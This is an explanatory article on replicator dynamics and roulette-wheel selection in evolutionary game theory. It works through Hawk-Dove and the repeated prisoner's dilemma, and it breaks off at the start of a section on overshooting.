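# Replicator dynamics and fitness-proportional selection: continuous and generational adaptation in repeated games

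## What are replicator dynamics and fitness-proportional selection?

Replicator dynamics and fitness-proportional selection are two rules for how a population changes when its more successful members multiply faster. Replicator dynamics belong to evolutionary game theory, which biologists and economists use to study strategic behaviour in large populations. Under this rule, each strategy's share of the population changes continuously, with a growth rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Fitness-proportional selection, also called roulette-wheel selection, belongs to evolutionary computation, the practice of breeding candidate solutions to a problem. In each generation, a new population of the same size replaces the old one, and each strategy has offspring, on average, in proportion to its fitness.

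Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, contrast this approach with classical game theory, where a rational player picks the option that maximises a payoff. In the evolutionary version, members of a population don't need to reason. Each uses some strategy, and strategies with high payoffs spread by inheritance, learning, copying or infection. A strategy's payoff depends on what the other members do, so changes in the mix of strategies change the payoffs, which then change the mix again.

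### A game and its payoff matrix

Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) defines a symmetric two-player game as one in which both players choose from the same strategies and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their opponent's, not on which player they are. A single square payoff matrix therefore describes the whole game. Its entry a_ij is the payoff for playing strategy i against strategy j.

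A common teaching example is Hawk-Dove, a contest between two animals of the same species over some resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury. A Dove only threatens, and retreats from a real attack. The payoffs to the animal in the row are:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

The payoffs come from Richard Dawkins's scores, which the study guide Bibliomania's *The Selfish Gene* lists as 50 for a win, 0 for a loss, −100 for a serious injury and −10 for time wasted in threatening. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be seriously injured, so each averages (50 − 100)/2 = −25. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the resource and earns 50, while the Dove runs away and earns 0. When two Doves meet, both waste time, so the winner nets 40 and the loser −10, for an average of 15. A teaching page from the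 College of the Holy Cross explicitly assumes that an injured Hawk survives and recovers fully before its next contest, so a negative payoff does not mean death. In biology, a payoff measures reproductive success relative to a baseline, and that baseline will matter for the roulette wheel.

Suppose a large population of such animals meets at random. The population state is the list of shares x_i of the population using each strategy i, and the shares sum to 1. With two strategies, the state can be described by x, the share of Hawks. A Hawk then earns −25x + 50(1 − x) = 50 − 75x on average, and a Dove earns 15(1 − x). When Hawks are rare, they earn nearly 50 while Doves earn about 15. A lone Dove in a population of Hawks does better than they do, earning 0 rather than −25. The teaching handout *Hawk/Dove example from Dawkins* shows that both strategies earn 6.25 at x = 7/12.

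The payoff of 6.25 is rather low. In a population of only Doves, each would earn 15, and the average payoff is highest, at about 16.7, when one in six is a Hawk. Selection acts on differences between strategies and does not guarantee that the population as a whole does well.

A population state is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy would earn more than those in use. An all-Dove population is not an equilibrium, because a Hawk would earn 50 there, which is more than the Doves earn. An all-Hawk population is not one either, because a Dove would earn 0 and the Hawks earn less than that. The mix with 7/12 Hawks is a Nash equilibrium.

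A Nash equilibrium can still be unstable. In the Stag Hunt, another of Sandholm's examples, a player can hunt hare for a sure payoff h, or hunt stag for a larger payoff s that comes only if the partner also hunts stag. When the share of stag hunters is exactly h/s, both strategies earn h and the state is a Nash equilibrium. But if that share rises slightly, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare, and the share keeps rising.

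John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a stricter test in 1973. An evolutionarily stable state (ESS) is a state whose mix of strategies does better against every nearby state than that state does against itself. In Hawk-Dove, suppose the share of Hawks has drifted to x. A group made up of 7/12 Hawks and 5/12 Doves would now beat the population's average payoff by

(7/12 − x)(35 − 60x) = 60(7/12 − x)²

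which is positive for every x other than 7/12. So the mix is an ESS, and the condition holds here for distant states as well as near ones.

ESS originally stood for evolutionarily stable *strategy*. Maynard Smith had in mind a population whose members all randomise in the same way, each playing Hawk with probability 7/12. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) states the definition for population states, which also covers a population where 7/12 of the animals always play Hawk and the rest never do. The arithmetic is the same, but Sandholm finds it curious that a stability test for identical, randomising animals has any bearing on a population of fixed types.

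### The replicator equation

An ESS is a static notion, with no account of how the shares move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* accordingly separates two approaches to the subject, one that relies on the ESS and one that models the changing frequencies explicitly, and describes the fit between static and dynamic stability as imperfect at best. The best-known explicit model is the replicator equation:

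dx_i/dt = x_i [π_i(x) − π̄(x)]

π_i(x) is the average payoff to strategy i when the population state is x; for random meetings, it is the sum of a_ij x_j over all opposing strategies j. π̄(x) is the average payoff in the whole population. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes, and the bracket on the right is the strategy's payoff advantage over the average, so above-average strategies grow and below-average ones shrink. The factor x_i is there because new users of a strategy come from existing users. An excellent strategy that is very rare therefore spreads slowly at first, and an absent one stays absent. Subtracting the average keeps the shares summing to 1.

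Taylor and Jonker derived the equation from exponential growth. If n_i individuals use strategy i and their number grows at a rate equal to their payoff, then dn_i/dt = π_i n_i, and the total population N grows at the average rate π̄. Differentiating the share x_i = n_i/N gives the equation above, in which N no longer appears.

For Hawk-Dove the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(35 − 60x)

The right-hand side is positive when x lies between 0 and 7/12 and negative when x lies between 7/12 and 1. From any start that includes both types, the share of Hawks therefore moves towards 7/12 and never crosses it. This state is asymptotically stable, which means that after any small disturbance the population stays close to it and returns to it. Populations of only Hawks or only Doves also stay the same, but only because there is no other type to copy. Adding a few individuals of the missing type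 is enough to make the shares change. The scale of the payoffs affects only the speed. Dividing every payoff by 100 would make the population follow the same path a hundred times more slowly.

The replicator equation can describe births and deaths, but Sandholm also derives it from imitation. Every so often, each member of the population looks at another member at random and, if the other has the higher payoff, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The expected change in the strategies' shares is then exactly the replicator equation, so economists can apply it to people who change strategy many times in their lives.

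Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund introduced the name "replicator dynamics" in 1983, five years after Taylor and Jonker's paper, taking the word "replicator" from Dawkins. Sigmund's *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (1984) uses the term for anything that can, in principle, give rise to an unlimited series of copies and that comes in variants whose properties may influence the number of copies. Genes are the obvious example. Equations of this type were much older in population genetics, where Fisher, Haldane and Wright had studied how selection affects gene frequencies. Sigmund gives a differential equation for generations that blend into each other and a difference equation for generations that stay separate. He observes that the differential equation is considerably easier to handle in genetics, but its derivation is less clear.

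### Selection by roulette wheel

Fitness-proportional selection comes from the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland developed by the mid-1960s. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland recalls that the first attempts to combine computing and evolution fared poorly because they relied on mutation rather than mating to produce new combinations. His book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) became the main reference for the method. Most of the theory concerns Holland's version and close variants of it. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, calls Holland's version the canonical genetic algorithm. Each member of the population is a string of 0s and 1s that encodes a candidate solution. Selection in a population of N members works as follows.

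1. Evaluate every member, which gives member k a score f_k.
2. Normalise the scores by dividing each one by the population's average score. The result is the number of copies that the member can expect. Dividing it again by N gives the probability that one spin of the wheel picks that member.
3. Spin a roulette wheel on which every member has a slice in proportion to its score. Do this N times and copy the winner each time. Winners stay on the wheel, so one member may win repeatedly and another not at all.
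4. Replace the old population with the N copies.

For strategies in a game, the expected result is a simple formula. If f_i is the fitness of strategy i and f̄ the average fitness, the expected share of strategy i in the next generation is

x_i′ = x_i f_i(x) / f̄(x)

This is the replicator map, the generational counterpart of the replicator equation. The roulette wheel adds chance to it.

Selection probabilities cannot be negative, so fitness-proportional selection cannot use Hawk-Dove's negative payoffs directly. Modelers usually add a constant, the baseline fitness C, to every payoff, so that f_i = π_i + C. The same constant appears in the equation Sigmund gives for games with separate generations. Any C above 25 makes every Hawk-Dove fitness positive. In a population of 50 Hawks and 50 Doves, Hawks earn 12.5 and Doves 7.5. With C = 40, their fitnesses are 52.5 and 47.5, and the average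 is 50. A Hawk can expect 1.05 copies of itself and a Dove 0.95, so the next generation should contain 52.5 Hawks. The actual number has a standard deviation of about 5, twice the size of the expected change. With C = 90, the expected number of Hawks would be only 51.25. The payoff matrix does not determine C, so the modeler has to choose it, and a larger C means weaker selection and smaller steps per generation.

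Whitley describes a way to reduce the scatter, in which one spin of a wheel with N equally spaced pointers around it picks all the parents. A member whose normalised score is 1.36 then receives one or two copies, whereas with repeated spins it could receive none or five. The expected number of copies is the same with both methods.

Programmers mostly use genetic algorithms to optimise something, such as the settings of a machine. Whitley points out that in such problems the evaluation of one string does not depend on any other string, although its fitness does, because fitness is measured as a share of the whole. In a game, the evaluation also depends on the rest of the population. A Hawk's score falls as Hawks multiply, even though its behaviour has not changed.

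After copying, the full genetic algorithm treats the N copies as an intermediate population and applies crossover and mutation to them before the next evaluation. Crossover pairs strings at random, cuts both at the same point and swaps the ends, so 111111 and 000000, cut after the second symbol, become 110000 and 001111. Mutation then flips an occasional symbol. Whitley puts the usual rate below 1 per cent per symbol, and Holland puts it at about one in 10,000. Holland considers crossover the more important operator because it tests pieces of good solutions in new combinations, while mutation guards against a population of identical strings that can evolve no further. Under selection alone, as under the replicator equation, a strategy that dies out cannot return. Crossover and mutation can produce strategies that no member had at the start, so a like-for-like comparison with replicator dynamics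 has to begin with selection alone.

Not every genetic algorithm replaces the whole population at once. In Holland's description, offspring replace low-fitness strings and the parents survive, so the population turns over more gradually than in the canonical version.

### How a repeated game becomes a matrix

Hawk-Dove ends after one encounter, but in a repeated game the same two players meet again and can react to what happened before. The standard case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S, where T > R > P > S. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both players are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

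After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability w, the continuation probability, and ends with probability 1 − w. A match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten rounds when w = 0.9. The ending is random because if both players knew which round was the last, either could defect in it without fearing a reaction.

A strategy for such a game is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then repeats the partner's previous move each round. Holland counts it among the most effective strategies known for this game.

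To turn these rules into a payoff matrix, one plays each pair out on paper. Take tit-for-tat against always-defect. The tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and gets S. From the second round on both players defect, and each gets P for as long as the match lasts. The second round happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, which gives an expected total of

S + wP + w²P + … = S + wP/(1 − w)

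Multiplying by 1 − w, in other words dividing by the expected number of rounds, turns this into a payoff per round of (1 − w)S + wP. The other pairs are no harder:

| | against always-cooperate | against always-defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | R | S | R |
| Always-defect | T | P | (1 − w)T + wP |
| Tit-for-tat | R | (1 − w)S + wP | R |

Fixing w and the four payoffs makes every entry a number and turns the repeated game into an ordinary symmetric game with three strategies. Both rules then apply to it exactly as they do to Hawk-Dove. As w increases, a defector's payoff against tit-for-tat falls from nearly T towards P. The first and third rows differ only in the middle column, so always-cooperate and tit-for-tat earn the same when there are no defectors, and selection does not change their relative shares.

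A modeller can fill the payoff matrix with totals per match or averages per round. Totals are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − w). Under the replicator equation, this only makes the population follow the same path faster. But if the baseline fitness C stays the same, the larger payoffs strengthen fitness-proportional selection, so the population changes more in each generation.

The same reduction works for far more complicated strategies. In an experiment Holland recounts, Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest let a strategy respond to the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 such histories, and a string of 64 moves, one for each history, describes a strategy completely. If 0 stands for defection, a string of 64 zeros is always-defect. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, about 18 quintillion, so nobody could write out the full matrix. But only the strategies present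 in the population matter at any moment, and Axelrod and Forrest could use each string's average payoff under repeated play as its fitness. When strategies involve chance or players make mistakes, a modeller can estimate the matrix entries by averaging over many simulated matches.

### Rounds and generations

A repeated game in an evolving population has two time scales, and "adaptation" can refer to either. The first is the sequence of rounds within a match. A tit-for-tat player who answers a defection with a defection changes moves, but the player's strategy and the population state stay the same. The second is the time between matches, when reproduction or imitation changes the shares of the strategies, even if no player reacts to anything. The probability w belongs to the first time scale because it governs how long two partners stay together, not how many generations pass.

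A payoff matrix is based on the assumption that the population's composition stays fixed during each match, so each entry summarises a whole match and selection acts only afterwards. In the generational model, everyone plays, the scores are totalled, and then the whole population changes in one step. Those scores are out of date when the new generation starts to play, because they were earned against the previous mix of opponents. The replicator equation has no such delay, because payoffs and population shares change together continuously.

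Taylor and Jonker proved that, leaving aside certain degenerate cases, an ESS is always stable when the population changes continuously. They also saw that the same state can be unstable with separate generations, because a population that changes in steps can overshoot it. Hawk-Dove, the Stag Hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma can each be reduced to a payoff matrix that works with either rule. A researcher who wants to predict where a population will end up has to choose one and needs to know whether the choice affects the answer.

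## When do the two rules describe the same process?

Replicator dynamics and fitness-proportional selection describe nearly the same process when selection changes the population only a little in each generation. The expected result of roulette-wheel selection is given by the replicator map. Each generation of the map moves the population one straight step in the direction given by the replicator equation, and the baseline fitness C largely determines the length of that step.

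### From the wheel to the map

Take a population of N members in which n_i members use strategy i, each with fitness f_i. Their slices of the wheel add up to n_i f_i, and all the slices together add up to N times the average fitness f̄. One spin therefore picks a user of strategy i with probability

p_i = n_i f_i / (N f̄) = x_i f_i / f̄

N spins pick N p_i members of type i on average, so the type's expected share of the next generation is p_i = x_i f_i / f̄, which is the replicator map.

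The formula gives the expected result of one generation from a known state. Applying it twice does not generally give the expected state two generations later, because the probabilities in the second generation depend non-linearly on the shares that the first generation's random spins produced. The difference is small in a very large population, where the actual shares stay close to the expected ones.

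*Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) derives the infinite-population limit from the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model in population genetics in which a whole generation reproduces at once and each member of the next generation has a randomly drawn parent. If the chance of being a parent is proportional to fitness, this process is the same as roulette-wheel selection. The random part of the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so an infinite population follows the replicator map exactly. The paper studies games with two separate roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder, but the same reasoning works for one population.

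### Baseline fitness as a step size

Now write fitness as payoff plus baseline, f_i = C + π_i. The average fitness is then C + π̄, and subtracting x_i from both sides of the map gives

x_i′ − x_i = x_i (π_i − π̄) / (C + π̄)

The numerator is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, and the denominator is the same for every strategy, so one generation moves the population in the direction given by the equation, with a time step of 1/(C + π̄). This is Euler's method, which solves a differential equation numerically by calculating the rate of change at the current state, following it in a straight line for a short time, and repeating. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) describes the map this way and calls C the background fitness. Taylor and Jonker had already derived the case C = 1, in which a payoff of −1 means dying without offspring. They noted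 that the approximation to the continuous equation improves as 1 + π̄ increases.

Take Hawk-Dove with C = 26, just above the minimum, and a population of half Hawks and half Doves. Hawks earn 12.5 and Doves 7.5, so their fitnesses are 38.5 and 33.5, and the average is 36. The next share of Hawks is

0.5 × 38.5 / 36 = 0.5347

The replicator equation gives the same number. At x = 0.5, the share of Hawks grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 per unit of time. One generation lasts 1/36 of a unit, so the share grows by 1.25/36 = 0.0347 per generation.

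A population that followed the replicator equation continuously for 1/36 of a unit would reach 52.84 per cent Hawks, a little less than the map's 53.47. The advantage of being a Hawk shrinks as Hawks multiply, and the equation updates it continuously, while the map applies the initial advantage of 5 for the whole generation. With C = 350, the first step is a tenth as long, 1/360 of a unit. Ten generations then cover about the same time and bring the population to 52.89 per cent, which reduces the gap from about 0.6 of a percentage point to 0.05.

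To reach continuous time, let C grow without limit and count C generations as one unit of time. The change per unit of time is

C (x_i′ − x_i) = x_i (π_i − π̄) / (1 + π̄/C)

and the denominator tends to 1, which leaves the replicator equation. Each generation changes less and less, but it takes more of them to cover the same time. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, takes the limit in this way, with a step size of 1/C. He also states that an ESS, which is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, is asymptotically stable under the map if C is large enough. How large it has to be depends on the game.

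Some authors express the baseline as a strength of selection. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty define fitness as 1 − s + sπ_i (they write w for s, but here w is the continuation probability). Dividing by s does not change relative fitness and gives a baseline of C = (1 − s)/s, so a selection strength of 0.01 corresponds to C = 99.

The time step varies even when C is constant, because the average payoff is also in the denominator. In Hawk-Dove with C = 26, a generation lasts 1/41 of a unit of time when nearly everyone is a Dove and almost a whole unit when nearly everyone is a Hawk. At 99 per cent Hawks, a Hawk's fitness is 1.75 and a Dove's is 26.15, so the share of Doves rises from 1 per cent to about 13 per cent in one generation. A baseline that makes every fitness positive can therefore still produce very strong selection in some states.

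### Riechmann's equivalence

In *Two Notes on Replication in Evolutionary Modelling*, the economist Riechmann (2001) argues that replicator dynamics and the replication step of an evolutionary algorithm have the same structure in their most basic forms, and concludes that game theorists and evolutionary programmers may use each other's tools and findings.

The algebra above supports the first claim, since in both cases a strategy's growth depends on its current share and on how its payoff compares with the average. Applying findings from one rule to the other is riskier, because the two rules can share a structure but differ in step length, and a result proved for continuous change can fail when the steps are long. The equivalence also covers only replication. The replicator equation does not include crossover, mutation, or the randomness of a limited number of spins. That randomness can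 eliminate a strategy whose expected share is well above zero.

### What carries over from one rule to the other

A rest point is a population state that a rule leaves unchanged. Taylor and Jonker observed that the two rules have the same rest points. As long as average fitness is positive, the map leaves a state unchanged exactly when x_i(π_i − π̄) is zero for every strategy, which is also the condition in the replicator equation. In Hawk-Dove, the rest points are 0, 7/12 and 1 under both rules, whatever the value of C. A rest point need not be equally stable under both rules.

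Raising every payoff by a constant k leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because the differences π_i − π̄ stay the same. In the map, it has the same effect as raising the baseline from C to C + k, which shortens the steps. For example, if both Hawks and Doves received an extra 64 points per contest, a generation that started with half Hawks and C = 26 would end with 51.25 per cent Hawks instead of 53.47.

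The replicator equation also stays the same if the constant applies only to meetings with one type of opponent. For instance, an extra 10 points for meeting a Dove raises everybody's average payoff by 10(1 − x). This shortens the map's steps where Doves are common and hardly changes them where Doves are rare.

Multiplying every payoff by k changes only the speed of the replicator equation. In the map with C = 0, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so nothing changes. With a positive C, it does not cancel:

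(C + kπ_i) / (C + kπ̄) = (C/k + π_i) / (C/k + π̄)

Multiplying the payoffs by k is therefore equivalent to dividing the baseline by k.

| Change to the payoffs | Replicator equation | Replicator map |
|---|---|---|
| Add k to all of them | No change | Same as raising C by k |
| Multiply all of them by k, with C = 0 | Same path, k times as fast | No change |
| Multiply all of them by k, with C > 0 | Same path, k times as fast | Same as dividing C by k |

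For repeated games, the last row means that adding a baseline of C to the total payoffs per match is equivalent to adding C(1 − w) to the average payoffs per round. When w = 0.9, for example, a baseline of 100 for totals is equivalent to a baseline of 10 for averages. Readers therefore need to know the scale of the payoffs to interpret C.

The rules also differ in how they combine payoffs that vary over time. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio x_i/x_j changes at a rate of π_i − π_j. Viossat shows that in the map, it changes by ln(C + π_i) − ln(C + π_j) in each generation. Suppose one strategy earns 1 and 9 in alternate generations while another always earns 4. With C = 0, the first strategy multiplies by 1 × 9 = 9 over two generations and the second by 4 × 4 = 16, before dividing by the average fitness. The steady strategy grows relative to the variable one even though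 its average payoff is lower, 4 against 5. With C = 100, the products are 101 × 109 = 11,009 and 104 × 104 = 10,816, so the variable strategy grows relative to the steady one. The same happens under the replicator equation if each payoff lasts equally long, because only average payoffs over time matter there.

### Three discrete processes with the same limit

The replicator map is one of several step-by-step processes that become the replicator equation when the steps are very small. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three such processes, from biology, economics and learning theory, each with time steps of length δ.

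The biological process is competition within a species. Each user of strategy i adds π_i δ individuals to the population during a step, so their number grows by a factor of 1 + δπ_i. The new share is

x_i′ = x_i (1 + δπ_i) / (1 + δπ̄)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by δ gives the replicator map with C = 1/δ. Computer scientists call this formula linear multiplicative weights.

The economic process is pairwise proportional imitation, a step-by-step version of the imitation that Sandholm used to derive the replicator equation. A member using strategy j observes a user of strategy i with probability x_i and switches in proportion to the payoff difference, so the flow from j to i during a step is δ x_j x_i (π_i − π_j) if strategy i earns more. If it earns less, the same expression is negative and measures a flow in the other direction. Adding up over all strategies j gives

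x_i′ = x_i + δ x_i (π_i − π̄)

This is Euler's method with a constant step δ. It doesn't divide by the average payoff, so adding a constant to all payoffs makes no difference. But δ has to be small enough to keep every share between 0 and 1.

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty show that a population that replaces itself all at once need not follow the replicator map. They keep the Wright–Fisher process but change the method of choosing parents. The chance that a parent has a given type equals that type's share of the population, plus a correction for how the type compares with the other in randomly drawn pairs. In an infinite population, this produces the constant-step formula of pairwise proportional imitation. The resulting rule therefore depends on the method of choosing parents as well as the timing of births and deaths.

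Exponential weights, the third process, come from learning theory. Each strategy has a running score y_i, which increases by δπ_i at every step, and its share of the population is proportional to exp(y_i). Raising a score by δπ_i multiplies its exponential by exp(δπ_i), so the new share is

x_i′ = x_i exp(δπ_i) / Σ_j x_j exp(δπ_j)

In evolutionary computation, this rule for choosing parents is called Boltzmann selection. Adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. If δ = 1 and the scores grow by the logarithm of fitness instead of by the payoff, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the rule becomes exactly the replicator map.

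For small δ, the changes under the three processes are approximately:

- **Replicator map:** δ x_i (π_i − π̄) − δ² π̄ x_i (π_i − π̄)
- **Pairwise proportional imitation:** δ x_i (π_i − π̄), with no further terms
- **Exponential weights:** δ x_i (π_i − π̄) + ½ δ² x_i [(π_i − π̄)² − v], where v is the variance of payoffs across the population

The first term is the same in all three. Dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero removes the δ² terms and leaves the replicator equation. In the map, the δ² term depends on the average payoff and slows the change when that average is positive. With exponential weights, the δ² term depends on how widely payoffs vary around the average.

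The next table shows the share of Hawks after one step of Hawk-Dove. The population starts with 10 per cent Hawks, and at that share Hawks earn 42.5 and Doves 13.5. The first row gives the share reached by following the replicator equation for the same time δ.

| | δ = 1/40 | δ = 1/400 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 17.8% | 10.67% |
| Replicator map, C = 1/δ | 14.6% | 10.63% |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 16.5% | 10.65% |
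| Exponential weights | 18.7% | 10.67% |

All four results are within 0.05 of a percentage point with the short step, but they range from 14.6 to 18.7 per cent with the long step. The map lags behind partly because its step actually lasts 1/(C + π̄) = 1/56.4, not 1/40. Over that shorter time, the replicator equation would bring the share of Hawks to only 15.3 per cent. When δ is large, such differences can determine whether a population settles down.

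### Payoffs from single encounters

So far, π_i has been the average payoff to strategy i against the whole population. Real individuals rarely know this average. They are more likely to know the result of their latest encounter, and they may copy someone who was merely lucky.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that a large population can follow the replicator equation even when individuals imitate each other based on the payoff from a single game. In his model, every individual plays one game against a random opponent. A randomly chosen individual then compares payoffs with another, who most likely played someone else. If the other earned more, the first copies the other's strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible difference. Earlier work had derived the replicator equation from imitation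 by assuming that individuals compare average payoffs and sometimes copy a less successful individual. Fontanari's proof, which he calls non-rigorous, needs neither assumption.

Hawk-Dove with half Hawks shows why the method works. Treat each entry in the payoff matrix as the payoff from a single encounter. The largest possible difference between a Hawk's payoff and a Dove's is 50, and the following four comparisons are equally likely:

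| Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Who may switch | Probability of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0 | Hawk | 0.5 |
| −25 | 15 | Hawk | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | Dove | 1.0 |
| 50 | 15 | Dove | 0.7 |

The Dove did better in two of the four comparisons. Averaged over all four, a Dove switches with probability 0.425 and a Hawk with probability 0.325. The difference of 0.1 is the difference in average payoffs, 5, divided by 50. Individual comparisons can be misleading, but the errors cancel across a large population because the probability of switching is proportional to the payoff difference.

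Fontanari also shows that the result fails when the probability is a non-linear function of the difference. If individuals always copied someone who earned more, however small the difference, Hawks and Doves in the example would switch equally often. The population would then rest at 1/2 Hawks instead of 7/12, even though Hawks earn 5 more on average at 1/2.

The roulette wheel passes the same test. If each member's slice is C plus its payoff from one encounter, the combined slice of all Hawks in a large population is almost exactly their number times the sum of C and their average payoff, so the replicator map still applies. Exponential weights fail the test if each member's own payoff goes into the exponential. With half Hawks and δ = 1/40, using payoffs from single encounters would raise the share of Hawks to 62 per cent in one step, compared with 53 per cent using average payoffs, because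 the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the Hawks that earned 50. The discrepancy is of order δ², so the continuous limit is still the replicator equation.

*What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull 1998) reviews other learning rules that lead to the replicator equation without anyone calculating a population average. In a model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, individuals have different aspiration levels, spread evenly over the range of possible payoffs. Anyone whose payoff falls below their aspiration level copies a random member of the population, without looking at that member's payoff. The probability of giving up strategy i is then a − bπ_i for some constants a and b. The share of strategy i gains x_i(a − bπ̄) from people who give up some strategy and copy a user of i, and loses x_i(a − bπ_i) from users of i who give it up. The net change is b x_i(π_i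 − π̄), which is the replicator equation with its speed scaled by b.

A single person's learning can have the same average effect. Börgers and Sarin studied two players who repeatedly play the same game and choose their moves at random. When move k earns a payoff V, the player raises the probability of k from x_k to x_k + δV(1 − x_k) and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. Averaged over the player's possible moves, the probability of k changes by δ x_k times the payoff advantage of k. For small δ, both players' probabilities therefore follow a two-population version of the replicator equation for a limited time. Weibull gives the example of a player who earns the same payoff whatever either player does. The replicator equation would leave this player's probabilities unchanged, but under the learning rule, choosing a move makes it more likely, so the player can end up always making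 the same move.

Weibull also describes Karl Schlag's work on why people might imitate in proportion to payoff differences. Schlag looked for rules that use only a person's own latest payoff and that of one other person, and that never lower the expected payoff in any stable environment. One of the best such rules is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

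### Overlapping generations

Viossat cites a model by Björnerstedt et al. (1996) that covers the cases between full replacement each generation and continuous change, and remarks that the degree of overlap between generations plays a similar role to C.

In this model, a random fraction τ of the population reproduces and dies at each step. A parent with strategy i leaves b + π_i offspring, where b is a background birth rate, and everyone else survives unchanged. One user of strategy i therefore becomes 1 − τ + τ(b + π_i) users on average. Dividing by the population's average growth gives

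x_i′ = x_i [1 − τ + τ(b + π_i)] / [1 − τ + τ(b + π̄)]

and dividing the numerator and denominator by τ turns this into the replicator map with

C = b + 1/τ − 1

Each unit of time contains 1/τ steps, so the average lifespan is always one unit. If τ = 1, the generations do not overlap and C = b. As τ approaches zero, C grows without limit and the population follows the replicator equation.

A moderate overlap may have less effect than expected. In Hawk-Dove with b = 26, replacing a tenth of the population at a time instead of all of it raises C only from 26 to 35. When half the population are Hawks, each parent leaves 36 offspring on average. For every 100 individuals, 90 survive and the other 10 leave 360 offspring, so four fifths of the next population are newborn. With τ = 0.01, C is 125.

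An evolutionary algorithm with a fixed population size does not have this problem. Suppose it replaces a random tenth of its members with winners of the roulette wheel and keeps the rest. The expected change is then exactly a tenth of the change in a full generation. In general, the time step is τ/(C + π̄), and the algorithm can make it as short as it likes without raising C. The extreme case is the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces and another dies. With roulette-wheel selection, a very large population then follows

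dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄) / (C + π̄)

which is a version of what Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty call the adjusted replicator equation. In a symmetric game with one population, the denominator affects only the speed, so the population takes the same path as under the replicator equation even if C is small. In a game with two separate populations, each has its own average payoff in the denominator. One population may then speed up relative to the other, and the path itself can change.

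## Do discrete generations settle down in games with two strategies?

Under fitness-proportional selection, a large population with two strategies always settles down if no entry in the payoff matrix is negative after the modeller has added the baseline C. It ends up in the same state as a population that follows the replicator equation from the same start. Other generational rules with the same continuous limit do not guarantee this. If their steps are long enough, the population can alternate between two states forever or behave chaotically.

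### A stability test for rest points

With two strategies, the share x of the first strategy describes the whole population. In a matrix game, the payoff difference π_1 − π_2 is a straight-line function of x that equals zero at a mixed equilibrium x*, so it has the form −m(x − x*) for some number m. In Hawk-Dove, the difference is 35 − 60x, which means that m = 60 and x* = 7/12. The replicator equation becomes

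dx/dt = −m x(1 − x)(x − x*)

For a differential equation, stability depends on the slope of the right-hand side at the rest point. If the slope is negative, the share falls when it is slightly too high and rises when it is slightly too low. Here the slope is −L, where

L = m x*(1 − x*)

L is the rate at which small deviations shrink. In Hawk-Dove it is 60 × 7/12 × 5/12, or about 14.6.

A map x′ = F(x) needs a different test, because F gives the next state and not a rate of change. If F has slope s at x*, a small deviation from x* is about s times as large one generation later. There are four cases:

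- **s between 0 and 1:** the deviation shrinks and stays on the same side of x*.
- **s between −1 and 0:** the deviation shrinks but changes sides every generation.
- **s below −1:** the population overshoots x* by more each time.
- **s above 1:** the population moves away from x* without crossing it.

The rest point is therefore asymptotically stable if the slope lies between −1 and 1. At exactly −1 or 1, the slope alone does not determine whether the rest point is asymptotically stable.

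Hofbauer compares the two stability tests for Euler's method. If the differential equation has slope −L at a rest point, a step of length h gives a map with slope 1 − hL there. A rest point that is unstable in continuous time (negative L) is therefore unstable in the map for every h, because the map's slope exceeds 1. A rest point that is stable in continuous time (positive L) remains stable in the map only if h is below 2/L.

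The replicator map takes Euler steps of length 1/(C + π̄), so its slope at a mixed equilibrium is

1 − L/(C + π̄*)

where π̄* is the average payoff at the equilibrium. The step length varies with x, but this does not affect the slope at x*, where the payoff difference is zero. In Hawk-Dove, π̄* = 6.25. With C = 26, the slope is 1 − 14.58/32.25, or about 0.55, so a small deviation loses almost half its size in each generation. With C = 350, the slope is 0.96, and a deviation takes about 17 generations to halve.

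The slope describes only small deviations from equilibrium, but here it also approximates large ones fairly well. If a population starts with 99 per cent Hawks and C = 26, the share of Hawks in the next five generations is 86.9, 72.0, 65.2, 61.9 and 60.2 per cent. The distance to the equilibrium of 58.3 per cent roughly halves each time, and the share never falls below it.

### Why fitness-proportional selection does not overshoot

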